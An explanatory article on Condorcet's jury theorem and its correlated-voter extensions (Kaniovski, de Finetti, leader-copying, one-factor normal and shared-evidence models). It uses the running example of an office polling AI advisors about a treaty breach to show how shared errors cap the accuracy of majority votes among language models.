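# Jury theorems with correlated voters, applied to panels of AI advisors

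## What a jury theorem says

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how the accuracy of a group's vote depends on the size of the group, given some premises about how accurate the members are and how their mistakes relate to one another. The oldest one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in a 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. Condorcet showed that if each member is right more often than wrong, and the members err independently, then a majority vote is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Scholars then largely forgot the theorem until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the name to a 1975 article by the political scientist Bernard Grofman.

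Since its revival, the theorem has mostly been used in debates about democracy and criminal juries, but people now apply the same reasoning to AI models. Someone who cannot check a model's answer can ask a second model and a third, and go with the majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe this as convening a panel, and give the example of several diagnostic systems reading one medical scan. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists fact checking, code review and grading other models' output among the jobs organizations now give to fixed panels. The reasoning relies on voters making their errors independently, but models that learned from overlapping data tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a panel of them can agree and still be wrong.

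Suppose a government office has to determine whether a treaty partner has deployed more missiles than the treaty allows. The office asks several AI advisors, and each answers yes or no. A panel here is any set of AI models or people that get the same question and whose answers someone combines. A panel member's competence, *p*, is the probability that it answers correctly. Each of the office's advisors has a competence of 0.7.

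### The premises

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that each member has a better than 50% chance of choosing it, and that the members' votes are independent. Independence means that, given the correct answer, knowing whether one member is right doesn't help predict whether another is.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The assumption is nearly trivial for the office's question, because the partner has either exceeded the limit or not, whatever the panel concludes. But it excludes some other questions. If the office asked whether it ought to withdraw from the treaty, part of the answer would depend on values, and some critics deny that there are facts about values for a vote to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more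 permissive and allows correctness to depend on logical, empirical or normative facts, as long as those facts do not depend on who votes or how. On that view, the more common problem in politics is a badly defined question. If the treaty leaves open whether missiles in storage count towards the limit, two advisors can give opposite answers without either being mistaken.

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the further simplifications in the textbook form of the theorem: there are exactly two alternatives, the group decides by simple majority, all members are equally competent, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. The same paper contains a generalisation that doesn't require equal competence. If average competence is above one half, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right, however unevenly competence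 is distributed. In a small group, an average above one half may not be enough. Three members with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, so the office would do far better to listen to the perfect member alone.

### The formula, worked for the office's panel

Let *n* be the size of the panel, and let it be odd so that no ties arise. The majority is right whenever more than half the members are, so its accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways in which that can happen:

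$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of members who answer correctly. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a particular set of *k* members is right and the rest are wrong, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sets. Multiplying the individual probabilities is valid only because the votes are independent, and the calculation uses independence nowhere else.

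If three independent advisors are each right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 appears because any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a single advisor. The table below gives the same calculation for larger panels and other levels of competence.

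| Panel size | p = 0.3 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 59.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 62.1% | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 67.9% | 97.4% | over 99.99% |

The column for 0.7 is the office's baseline, the accuracy its panel would have if the advisors were independent. An even-sized panel needs a rule for ties. If a coin toss settles them, adding one member to an odd-sized panel does not make it more accurate, which is why the figure Sasahara and colleagues give for 14 advisors at 0.7, 0.938, is also the figure for 13.

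How fast a panel's accuracy rises with its size depends heavily on its members' competence. Grofman and colleagues point out that thirteen members at 0.8 are enough to pass 99%. But 21 members at 0.55 are still slightly less accurate together than one advisor at 0.7.

When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time and a majority of nine 9.9%, and the figure falls towards zero as more join. If each is right exactly half the time, the size of the panel makes no difference. For the office, this decline matters most on questions that its advisors are likely to get wrong, even though they are good on average.

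### Why independent errors cancel

Each independent vote is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on the correct answer 70% of the time. Ten tosses might give the correct answer only four times, but in a thousand tosses the share of correct answers will almost certainly be close to 70%, well over half. This is the law of large numbers, and it is enough to prove that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

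Accuracy also rises at every step because new members are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a correct one. Suppose the office has three advisors and adds two. The newcomers can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority when only one of the three was right and both newcomers are right, which has a probability of about 9.3%. The probability that they overturn a correct majority is about 4.0%. The difference, 5.3 points, is the increase from 78.4% to 83.7% in the table. For any odd panel size, the ratio of the first probability to the second is *p* to 1 − *p*, here seven to three, so each added pair helps as long as *p* is above one half. The gains shrink as the panel grows because close splits become rarer.

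The benefit of a majority vote depends on members going wrong on different questions. An idiosyncratic error is one that a single member makes and the others mostly do not, while a shared error is one that most members make on the same question for a common reason. Suppose the office asks three advisors the same 1,000 questions and each gets 300 wrong. If their errors are independent, two or more advisors will be wrong together on about 216 questions, and the majority will be right on the others. If all three miss the same 300 questions, the majority misses them too, and the office gains nothing by asking three advisors instead of one. Real panels fall between these two cases, and how much they gain depends on the correlation between their members' errors.

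If advisors' errors are independent, even a good panel is usually divided, which users may find disconcerting. Nine independent advisors who are each right with probability 0.7 are unanimous in only about 4% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues studied how often at least two members end up on each side. With 20 independent advisors at 0.9, this happens in about 61% of consultations, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. At 0.7, such a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel reaches 14 members. (The two events overlap, since a divided panel can have a correct majority.) An office that treated every disagreement as a sign of malfunction would distrust panels that were working exactly as Condorcet's premises imply.

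### Independence given the true answer

Independent advisors can still agree often. Two such advisors with a competence of 0.7 are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they give the same answer 58% of the time. At a competence of 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. Good advisors agree often because each is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that their errors are related.

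The theorem's independence premise applies with the truth held fixed. Suppose the partner really has breached the limit, so each advisor has a 70% chance of answering yes. If the office learns that one advisor wrongly answered no, and the chance that a second advisor is right is still 70%, the two are independent. If that chance drops to 50%, they share errors. Before the office knows the truth, a yes from the first advisor does make a yes from the second more likely (58% rather than 50%, if both answers start out equally likely). The theorem allows for this link because it arises from both advisors responding to the same facts.

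Preventing the advisors from reading each other's answers does not guarantee independence in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that it does, because votes that don't causally influence one another can still be correlated when they are based on the same evidence or background.

Holding the truth fixed also makes the competence condition stricter, because members must be right more often than wrong both when there is a breach and when there is none. If 70% of the cases that reach the office involve no breach, a model that always answers "no breach" is right 70% of the time, and so is a panel of such models, whatever its size. Given the true answer, their votes are trivially independent because they never vary, but the panel fails the competence condition because its members are always wrong when there is a breach. Condorcet's own version doesn't need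 the stricter condition because he implicitly assumed that the two kinds of mistake, a false alarm and a missed breach, were equally probable for each voter, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Condorcet jury theorem* notes.

### Sincere reports

The calculation also assumes that members vote sincerely, reporting what their evidence suggests. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks questioned whether rational voters would do so, even when all of them want the group to be right. In their model, sincere voting is not a Nash equilibrium, because a member who expects the others to vote sincerely can do better by voting insincerely.

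In a panel of nine, one member's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight are split four to four, so a strategic member asks what is most likely to be true in that event. In the office's symmetric case, the eight votes cancel out and the member should still vote according to their own evidence. This changes if members detect 90% of breaches but also raise a false alarm in 40% of the cases without one. Because members seldom miss a breach, four votes for "no breach" are then strong evidence that there was none. Suppose both answers were equally likely at the outset and a member's own evidence points to a breach. If the member's colleagues vote sincerely and split four to four, the chance of a breach is only about 4%, so the member should vote no. If everyone reasons this way, the votes stop carrying information.

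*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan 1998) shows why this is much less of a problem when all members share one goal. The best combination of voting strategies available to them is then an equilibrium, since no member could improve on it by deviating alone, and it does at least as well as sincere voting. Strategic voting is also a separate problem from correlated errors. If an office queries each model separately, without mentioning the other advisors or the voting rule, the model has little reason to vote strategically.

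### How people assemble panels of AI advisors

The simplest panel is one model asked the same question many times. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the answers can differ, and the user takes the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency. It removes errors that vary from run to run, so its benefit depends on how many of the model's errors do. A model with a competence of 0.7 might have a 70% chance of being right on each question every time it is asked, in which case repeated sampling behaves much as Condorcet described. But if the model reliably gets 70% of questions right and reliably gets the other 30% wrong, taking the most common of a thousand answers is no more accurate than asking once.

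*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers, built on the same underlying model but given different inputs, to sort speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The paper uses Condorcet's formula to justify taking the majority vote, but concedes that the formula's independence assumption fails.

Other panels combine several models from one developer, with or without a model from another developer. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of answers, tested ten three-member juries. The best of these had two members from Microsoft's Phi-4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3.

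The most ambitious design uses models from many developers, in the hope that models trained on different data will have different blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families and found that the panel provided roughly as much information as two independent votes.

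## How correlated votes change a majority

The error correlation, written φ, measures how closely two panel members' right-or-wrong records match over a set of questions. It is 0 if the records have no linear relation and 1 if they are identical. If any two of the office's advisors have an error correlation of 0.3, they are both wrong on 15.3% of questions, up from 9% under independence, because correlation adds φ*p*(1 − *p*) to the probability of a joint error. When one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is 51% rather than 30%.

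### The variance of the vote

Each member scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of correct votes is the average of these scores, and the majority is right when the share is above one half. Correlation changes how much this share varies from question to question, but its expected value stays at *p*.

A single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and two different members' scores have a covariance of φ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the sum of *n* scores consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of members. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share:

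$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,\varphi\,p(1-p)}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\varphi]}{n}$$

If φ is 0, the variance of the share shrinks to zero as the panel grows, by the law of large numbers. If φ is positive, the variance falls towards *p*(1 − *p*)φ but never below it, because in a large panel the covariances far outnumber the variances. For independent advisors with an accuracy of 0.7, the standard deviation of the share is 15 percentage points for a panel of nine and under 5 points for a panel of 101. With the same accuracy and φ = 0.3, it is 28 points for nine advisors and 25 for 101, and adding more advisors would not bring it below 25.

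Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, uses the variance *V* to limit the chance of a wrong majority to at most *V*/(*V* + (*p* − ½)²). If *V* goes to zero, so does the chance of a wrong majority. If φ stays at 0.1, the inequality guarantees only that a very large panel of the office's advisors is wrong at most 34% of the time, which is higher than the 30% error rate of a single advisor. The panel's true error rate may be much lower, but *p* and φ do not determine it.

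Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, found that a majority of three jurors with a competence of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. The result can vary because competence and pairwise correlation determine how often two members are right together, but not how often all three are. For three of the office's advisors, with *p* = 0.7 and φ = 0.2, the same calculation gives a range from 60.4% to 86.8%. At the low end, all three are never wrong together, but on 39.6% of questions two are wrong and outvote the third. At the high end, two are never wrong without the third, so either one member errs and is outvoted, or all three err together.

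Each of Kaniovski's two theorems picks out one distribution from such a range. The first assumes no correlation beyond the pairwise kind. Positive correlation then makes a competent majority less accurate, and negative correlation makes it more accurate. For three of the office's advisors the accuracy is 0.784 − 0.252φ, so the panel does worse than a single advisor once φ passes one third. In this model, enlarging a positively correlated panel can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it after that. But the model is valid only if φ is at most 2/(*n* − 1), which at φ = 0.2 rules out panels of more than eleven. It therefore can't be used for large panels with a fixed correlation.

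The second theorem uses the distribution that has the required *p* and φ but is otherwise as close as possible, in squared distance, to independent voting. Under simple majority rule, correlation then does not change the majority's accuracy, which stays at 78.4% for the three advisors. Kaniovski (2009) proved in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* that distributions with this property exist for juries of any size. An office that knows its advisors' competence and pairwise correlations therefore still needs to know how errors cluster across the whole panel.

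### Success rates that vary by question

For large panels, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti describes correlated votes when the voters are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes. De Finetti proved that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if a success rate *Q* were first drawn at random for the question, and each voter then answered correctly with probability *Q*, independently of the others. The votes are correlated only because they share *Q*. This description fits a real panel of different models best if the office treats its members as interchangeable draws from one large pool.

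Competence *p* is the average of *Q* over questions. The covariance between two votes equals the variance of *Q*, so φ is that variance divided by *p*(1 − *p*). The floor in the variance formula, *p*(1 − *p*)φ, is therefore the variance of *Q*. Adding advisors averages out the randomness in individual votes but leaves the variation in *Q* between questions.

Once *Q* is fixed, Condorcet's theorem applies, so the majority of a very large panel is almost certainly right if *Q* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Averaged over questions, the probability that this majority is right equals the probability that *Q* exceeds one half, plus half the probability that *Q* is exactly one half. A question is misleading if its *Q* is below one half, meaning that the members' shared evidence or background makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

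Two imaginary pools of advisors show how much this matters. In pool A, the success rate is 0.55 on 62.5% of questions and 0.95 on the rest. In pool B, it is 0.85 on 62.5% and 0.45 on the rest. Both pools have an average competence of 0.7 and an error correlation of about 0.18.

| Panel size | Majority right, pool A | Majority right, pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 76% | 76% |
| 21 | 80% | 75% |
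| 101 | 90% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 62.5% |

Panels of nine from either pool are equally accurate, so an office that tested panels of that size would see no difference. Pool A has no misleading questions, so its majority approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows. In pool B, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions, and beyond a certain size these losses exceed the gains on the other questions. A panel of 101 from pool B is less accurate than one of its members.

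*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) recounts how the economist Krishna Ladha used de Finetti's theorem in 1993 to prove a jury theorem for exchangeable voters. Any such theorem needs some restriction on the success rates, because Pool B shows that an average success rate above one half isn't enough.

A high enough φ guarantees that some questions are misleading. If *Q* averages 0.7 and never falls below one half, its variance is at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which corresponds to a φ of 0.286. If exchangeable advisors with an average accuracy of 0.7 have a φ above 0.286, their success rate must fall below one half on some questions, and enlarging the panel cannot bring the majority's accuracy arbitrarily close to 1. With a lower φ, there may or may not be misleading questions, as the two pools show.

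### Copying a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the simplest well-studied model of dependence in 1989. It has only two success rates. A leader forms an opinion, and each voter copies it with probability *r* and otherwise judges independently. Kaniovski notes that the leader can represent any common influence, such as the quality of the evidence in court.

Suppose the leader is also right 70% of the time. When the leader is right, each advisor is right with probability *r* + 0.7(1 − *r*), which is always above one half. When the leader is wrong, only advisors who don't copy the leader can be right, so this probability drops to 0.7(1 − *r*). If *r* is below about 0.286, the lower probability is still above one half, and the majority of a large panel is right even when the leader is wrong. For larger *r*, the majority is right exactly when the leader is, which is 70% of the time.

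| Copying probability *r* | φ | 9 advisors | 21 advisors | 101 advisors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 86% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 83% | 84% | 83% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 72% | 70% | 70% |

The limits change abruptly at the threshold, but accuracy at realistic panel sizes changes gradually. With *r* = 0.3, an advisor's success rate when the leader is wrong is 0.49, close enough to one half that the majority of a 101-advisor panel is still right in many of those cases. Even with 1,001 advisors, the majority is right about 78% of the time overall. The office would be mistaken to read the final column as a forecast for nine advisors or to assume that 101 advisors must be better than 21.

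Later authors allowed the leader's competence to differ from the voters'. If the office's advisors copied a leader who was right 90% of the time, and copied often enough, the majority of a large panel would also be right 90% of the time. Pivato credits the philosopher David Estlund with showing in 1994 that opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make majority voting more reliable. Dependence can therefore help when it spreads a better judgment than the voters would reach alone, but the panel then also repeats the leader's mistakes.

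Copying probabilities are hard to observe, whereas anyone with the advisors' past answers can estimate a correlation. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the conversion between the two. When leader and voters are equally competent, φ = *r*². An error correlation of 0.25 therefore corresponds to copying half the time, and the threshold of 0.286 for *r* becomes a threshold of about 0.082 for φ. (The earlier figure of 0.286 was a ceiling on φ itself, for any exchangeable panel at 0.7. The two numbers coincide because both equal 1 − 1/(2*p*).)

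Karge also restates an earlier lower bound on a finite group's accuracy in terms of correlation. The bound is loose. For the office with *r* = 0.2, it guarantees 85% accuracy with 101 advisors (the actual figure is 97%) and only 28% with nine (the actual figure is 86%). If the voters differ in competence, every pair still has the same covariance, because covariance depends only on the leader's competence and influence. But the correlation varies from pair to pair, so Karge's threshold has to use the highest correlation in the group.

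These conversions hold only if the leader model describes the panel correctly. Pool A has an error correlation of 0.18, more than twice the threshold, but its large panels are still always right. An office that measured φ = 0.09 among its advisors could not conclude from this alone that a large panel's accuracy would be limited to 70%.

### A continuous common factor

Questions usually differ by degrees, so a model with a whole range of success rates may be more realistic. The one-factor normal model gives each member an unobserved continuous score on each question and counts the member as correct if the score clears a threshold. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it for language models. Member *j*'s score is

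$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where *U* is common to all members, *ξ*ⱼ is the member's own noise, and both follow a standard normal distribution. *U* measures how easy the question is for the whole panel. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two members' scores, and it is a different number from φ. At a competence of 0.7, latent correlations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 correspond to error correlations of about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.58.

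Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A member answers correctly when *Z*ⱼ is above −Φ⁻¹(*p*), which happens with probability *p*. Once *U* has taken some value *u*, only the members' own noise is left to vary, and the success rate for the question is

$$Q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

This is above one half whenever *u* is greater than −Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ. The probability of that, and so the accuracy of a very large majority, is

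$$P_\infty = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For the office, Φ⁻¹(0.7) is about 0.524, so the limit is about 95% for ρ = 0.1, 80% for ρ = 0.4 and 72% for ρ = 0.8. As long as ρ is between 0 and 1, the limit is above *p* but below 100%, so a very large panel is more accurate than one member but can still be wrong. A small panel can achieve most of this gain. With ρ = 0.4, nine advisors reach about 77%, and adding more would raise this by at most about three points.

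Turkmen and colleagues state the same limit as a lower bound on the error of the best possible rule for combining the answers. The formula assumes that all members are equally competent and equally correlated. Majority vote is then the best rule in this model, so counting the same votes differently would not reduce the bound.

They also checked the correlation model against real answers by giving twelve language models medical exam questions in true-or-false form. The estimated latent correlation between pairs of language models averaged 0.55. At a competence of 0.7, that average would limit a very large panel's accuracy to about 76%. Because the correlation model was fitted to pairs, it was certain to match them. A better test is how many language models err on the same question, and the predicted distribution of that number closely matched the observed one. When the language models classified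 film reviews, with 91% to 96% accuracy, the average latent correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, a panel whose members were each right 94% of the time would be only about one percentage point more accurate than a single member, however large the panel became.

Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, studied another source of variable success rates, in which each vote depends on the votes before it. The standard example is an urn holding seven balls marked "correct" and three marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same kind, so later votes are more likely to match earlier ones. According to Pivato's summary, a group whose votes follow this type of urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is more reliable than an individual but doesn't approach certainty. In the example, each voter is right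 70% of the time, φ is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the majority of a very large group is right about 91% of the time.

At the same φ of 0.09, the normal model also has a limit of about 91%, while the leader model's limit is 70%. The leader model's limit is lower because all of its bad questions have the same success rate, which at this φ is just below one half. In the other two models the success rates are spread out, and only about 9% of questions have a rate below one half. The fit to the medical questions is some evidence that language models' success rates are spread out in a similar way, though it comes from one dataset.

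### When a large majority still becomes certain

Several theorems identify conditions under which Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated voters. Most of them work by removing the floor on the variance. Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority still converges on the truth if the average correlation between voters is small enough. According to Kaniovski's summary, his conditions allow less dependence as the jury grows. This is consistent with the variance formula, in which a fixed φ matters more in a large panel than in a small one.

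Pivato's main theorem generalises this. It requires the average covariance between voters' errors to fall to zero as the group grows, and each voter's expected vote to point to the correct answer by some margin. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, questions with many possible answers, and numerical estimates. Some pairs of voters may be strongly correlated, such as neighbours in a social network, as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. Voters may also adjust their opinions towards one another's before voting, provided nobody has too much influence over the rest.

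This is encouraging for electorates, where most pairs of people have never met, but it helps the office little. If each new advisor's errors have the same correlation of 0.3 with those of every existing advisor, the average covariance stays the same, and Pivato's condition fails no matter how many advisors join. The condition would hold only if the office kept finding advisors whose errors were less and less correlated with those of the advisors it already had.

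Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem: The Dependent Case*, proved sufficient and necessary conditions for the jury theorem to hold. Their sufficient condition requires the covariances between all pairs of votes to sum to zero or less once the group is large enough, so negative covariances must offset any positive ones. The vote share then varies no more than it would under independence. Average competence can therefore approach one half as the group grows, provided the gap between them shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*. Their necessary conditions require average competence to exceed one half by a margin that depends on how much the vote share still varies around its average as the group grows.

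The same paper describes a large family of cases in which the average covariance stays positive and the majority still becomes certain. Pool A is a simple example. A vanishing covariance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for certainty. Their later article, *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (2012), gives a complete solution for exchangeable voters. In terms of success rates, certainty requires that *Q* exceed one half with probability one. For the office, the problem is therefore how many of its questions are misleading rather than how correlated its advisors are on average.

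### When negative correlation helps

If φ is negative, one member's mistake makes another's less likely, and the share of correct votes varies less than it would under independence. Suppose again that three advisors answer 1,000 questions and each gets 300 wrong, but no two are ever wrong on the same question, so the error correlation is −0.43. Exactly one advisor is wrong on 900 questions, and none is wrong on the other 100. The majority is therefore right on every question, compared with 78.4% under independence.

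Such strong opposition is possible only in small groups. As Kaniovski points out, three jurors cannot all be contrarians towards one another, because if two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them. Since a variance cannot be negative, the variance formula implies that if all pairs have the same φ, it must be at least −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.125 for a panel of nine and −0.01 for a panel of 101. However, large panels do not need strong negative correlation to prevent a wrong majority. At a competence of 0.7, spreading the mistakes evenly over the questions is enough.

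When all members share a success rate, the correlation φ can't be negative, because it is a variance divided by a positive number. Negative correlation requires members who are good at different things, so that the questions one finds hard are easier for the others. Pivato suggests that societies can encourage this through cognitive diversity, a free press and adversarial trials. He adds that opposing factions can help or hurt, because the correlation within each faction may reduce the majority's accuracy more than the opposition between factions improves it.

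The errors have to be negatively correlated, which is not the same as the advisors disagreeing often. Suppose the office has two independent advisors, each right 70% of the time, and adds a third model that always gives the opposite answer to the first. The errors of the first and third have a correlation of −1, but their votes cancel, so the second advisor decides every case. The panel is right 70% of the time, less often than three independent advisors with 70% accuracy would be, because the third model is right only 30% of the time.

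If each advisor is right less than half the time, negative correlation makes the majority less accurate. When three advisors are each right 30% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 21.6% of the time. If no two of them are ever right on the same question, the majority is never right. If their answers are always identical, it is right 30% of the time. The office would therefore prefer the advisors to be as correlated as possible on questions where they tend to be wrong.

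## Why a large panel can share one error

Suppose the treaty partner has hidden some of its missiles in tunnels, and the office gives every advisor the same satellite photographs. Most of the advisors will probably report that there is no breach. They haven't seen each other's answers, but the same photographs misled them all. A causal account explains this dependence, which an error correlation would only measure, and so helps the office see what it would have to change.

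### One body of evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) represents the causes of a jury's votes as a network of arrows. In Condorcet's model, an arrow runs from the truth directly to each vote, and nothing else connects the votes. In Dietrich and List's model, one arrow runs from the truth to the evidence, and a separate arrow runs from the evidence to each vote, so the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. If the partner has exceeded the limit, the photographs probably show too many missiles, and an advisor who examines them probably answers yes.

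The parental Markov condition, a rule from the theory of causal networks, is that a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. In Condorcet's network the only direct cause of a vote is the truth, so the votes are independent given the truth. In the other network the direct cause is the evidence, so the votes are independent given the evidence but usually not given the truth alone. Dietrich and List imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

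Condorcet's network would be accurate if each juror had a separate item of evidence, as though each had viewed the crime scene from a different position. The majority could approach certainty only if the supply of such items were endless. Real juries rarely have separate evidence, because courts require jurors to use only what is presented in the courtroom, and a jury of twelve hears no more of it than a jury of six. Likewise, when an office sends all its advisors the same file, adding advisors doesn't add evidence.

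Jurors who share evidence can still disagree, because one may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. Dietrich and List measure competence against an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. A juror's competence is the probability of voting as this observer would. It may be 0.95 when the evidence is clear and 0.55 when it is confusing, but it must always exceed one half. Evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

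Under these premises, as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to vote as the ideal observer would, so its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Extra jurors average out individual misreadings but add no evidence. If jurors interpret the evidence better, a smaller jury can get close to this limit, but the limit does not change.

In the model where voters copy a leader, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 100% as the group grows, provided copying is rare enough. When voters share the same evidence, any chance that it is misleading, however small, keeps that limit below 100%.

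### Which errors voting removes

Suppose the office's evidence is misleading on 10% of questions, and each advisor has a 0.75 probability of interpreting it as the ideal observer would. On the other 90%, the ordinary questions, each advisor is right with probability 0.75. On a misleading question, an advisor can be right only by misreading the evidence, which happens with probability 0.25. Average competence is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, as before, and the error correlation is only about 0.11.

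Let *P*ₙ be the accuracy that Condorcet's formula gives for *n* independent advisors with a competence of 0.75. The majority is right with probability *P*ₙ on an ordinary question and 1 − *P*ₙ on a misleading one, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\,P_n + 0.1\,(1-P_n) = 0.1 + 0.8\,P_n$$

For nine advisors, *P*ₙ is 0.951 and the overall accuracy is 86.1%, compared with 90.1% for nine independent advisors with a competence of 0.7. Since *P*ₙ cannot exceed 1, the panel's overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many advisors it has. The table shows where the majority's mistakes fall in an average set of 1,000 questions.

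| Panel size | Wrong on 900 ordinary questions | Wrong on 100 misleading questions | Total wrong | Total wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 75 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 141 | 84 | 225 | 216 |
| 9 | 44 | 95 | 139 | 99 |
| 21 | 6 | 99 | 105 | 26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A single advisor makes three quarters of its mistakes on ordinary questions. These errors are idiosyncratic, so the other advisors usually outvote them, and with 21 advisors almost none remain. On misleading questions, voting increases errors. A single advisor gets 25 of these questions right by misreading the evidence, but the majority outvotes most of these accidentally correct answers too. Nine advisors therefore get more of the misleading questions wrong than one advisor does, although they make fewer than half as many mistakes overall.

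The shared errors would be hard to notice in a trial with a small panel. A panel of three is right 77.5% of the time, less than one percentage point below a panel of three independent advisors. The difference grows to four points with nine advisors and eight points with 21.

Once the office has nine advisors, adding more can raise its accuracy by at most four more percentage points. If better photographs halved the number of misleading questions, the same nine advisors would be right 90.6% of the time, which is more than any number of advisors could achieve with the old evidence. Replacing the advisors with better interpreters, who agree with the ideal observer 95% of the time, would raise a single advisor's accuracy to 86% but leave the limit at 90%.

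The office could also give each advisor a different source. If each source were misleading 10% of the time, independently of the others, the advisors' errors would be independent again. A majority of nine would be right 90.1% of the time, and the ceiling on the panel's accuracy would disappear for as long as the office could find new sources.

### What a unanimous vote shows

When all nine advisors in this example agree, they are wrong 10% of the time. On an ordinary question, all nine are right 7.5% of the time and all nine are wrong about 0.0004% of the time. On a misleading question, these figures are reversed. Nearly every unanimous answer is therefore the one the evidence suggests, so it is wrong about as often as the evidence is misleading.

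Nine independent advisors with a competence of 0.7 would all be right on 4% of questions and all be wrong on 0.002%. About one in 2,000 of their unanimous answers would be wrong. Shared evidence makes unanimity nearly twice as common and a unanimous answer about 200 times as likely to be wrong.

| Vote | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 70% |
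| 6 to 3 | 87% | 93% |
| 7 to 2 | 89.7% | 98.6% |
| 8 to 1 | 89.96% | 99.7% |
| 9 to 0 | 90.0% | 99.95% |

When voters share the same evidence, a vote of seven to two supports the verdict almost as strongly as a unanimous one. More agreement could only make it clearer what the evidence suggests, and seven to two already leaves little doubt about that. Dietrich and List prove a general version of this for large juries. A jury that splits in the proportion expected from its members' competence, here three to one, supports its verdict as strongly as a unanimous jury.

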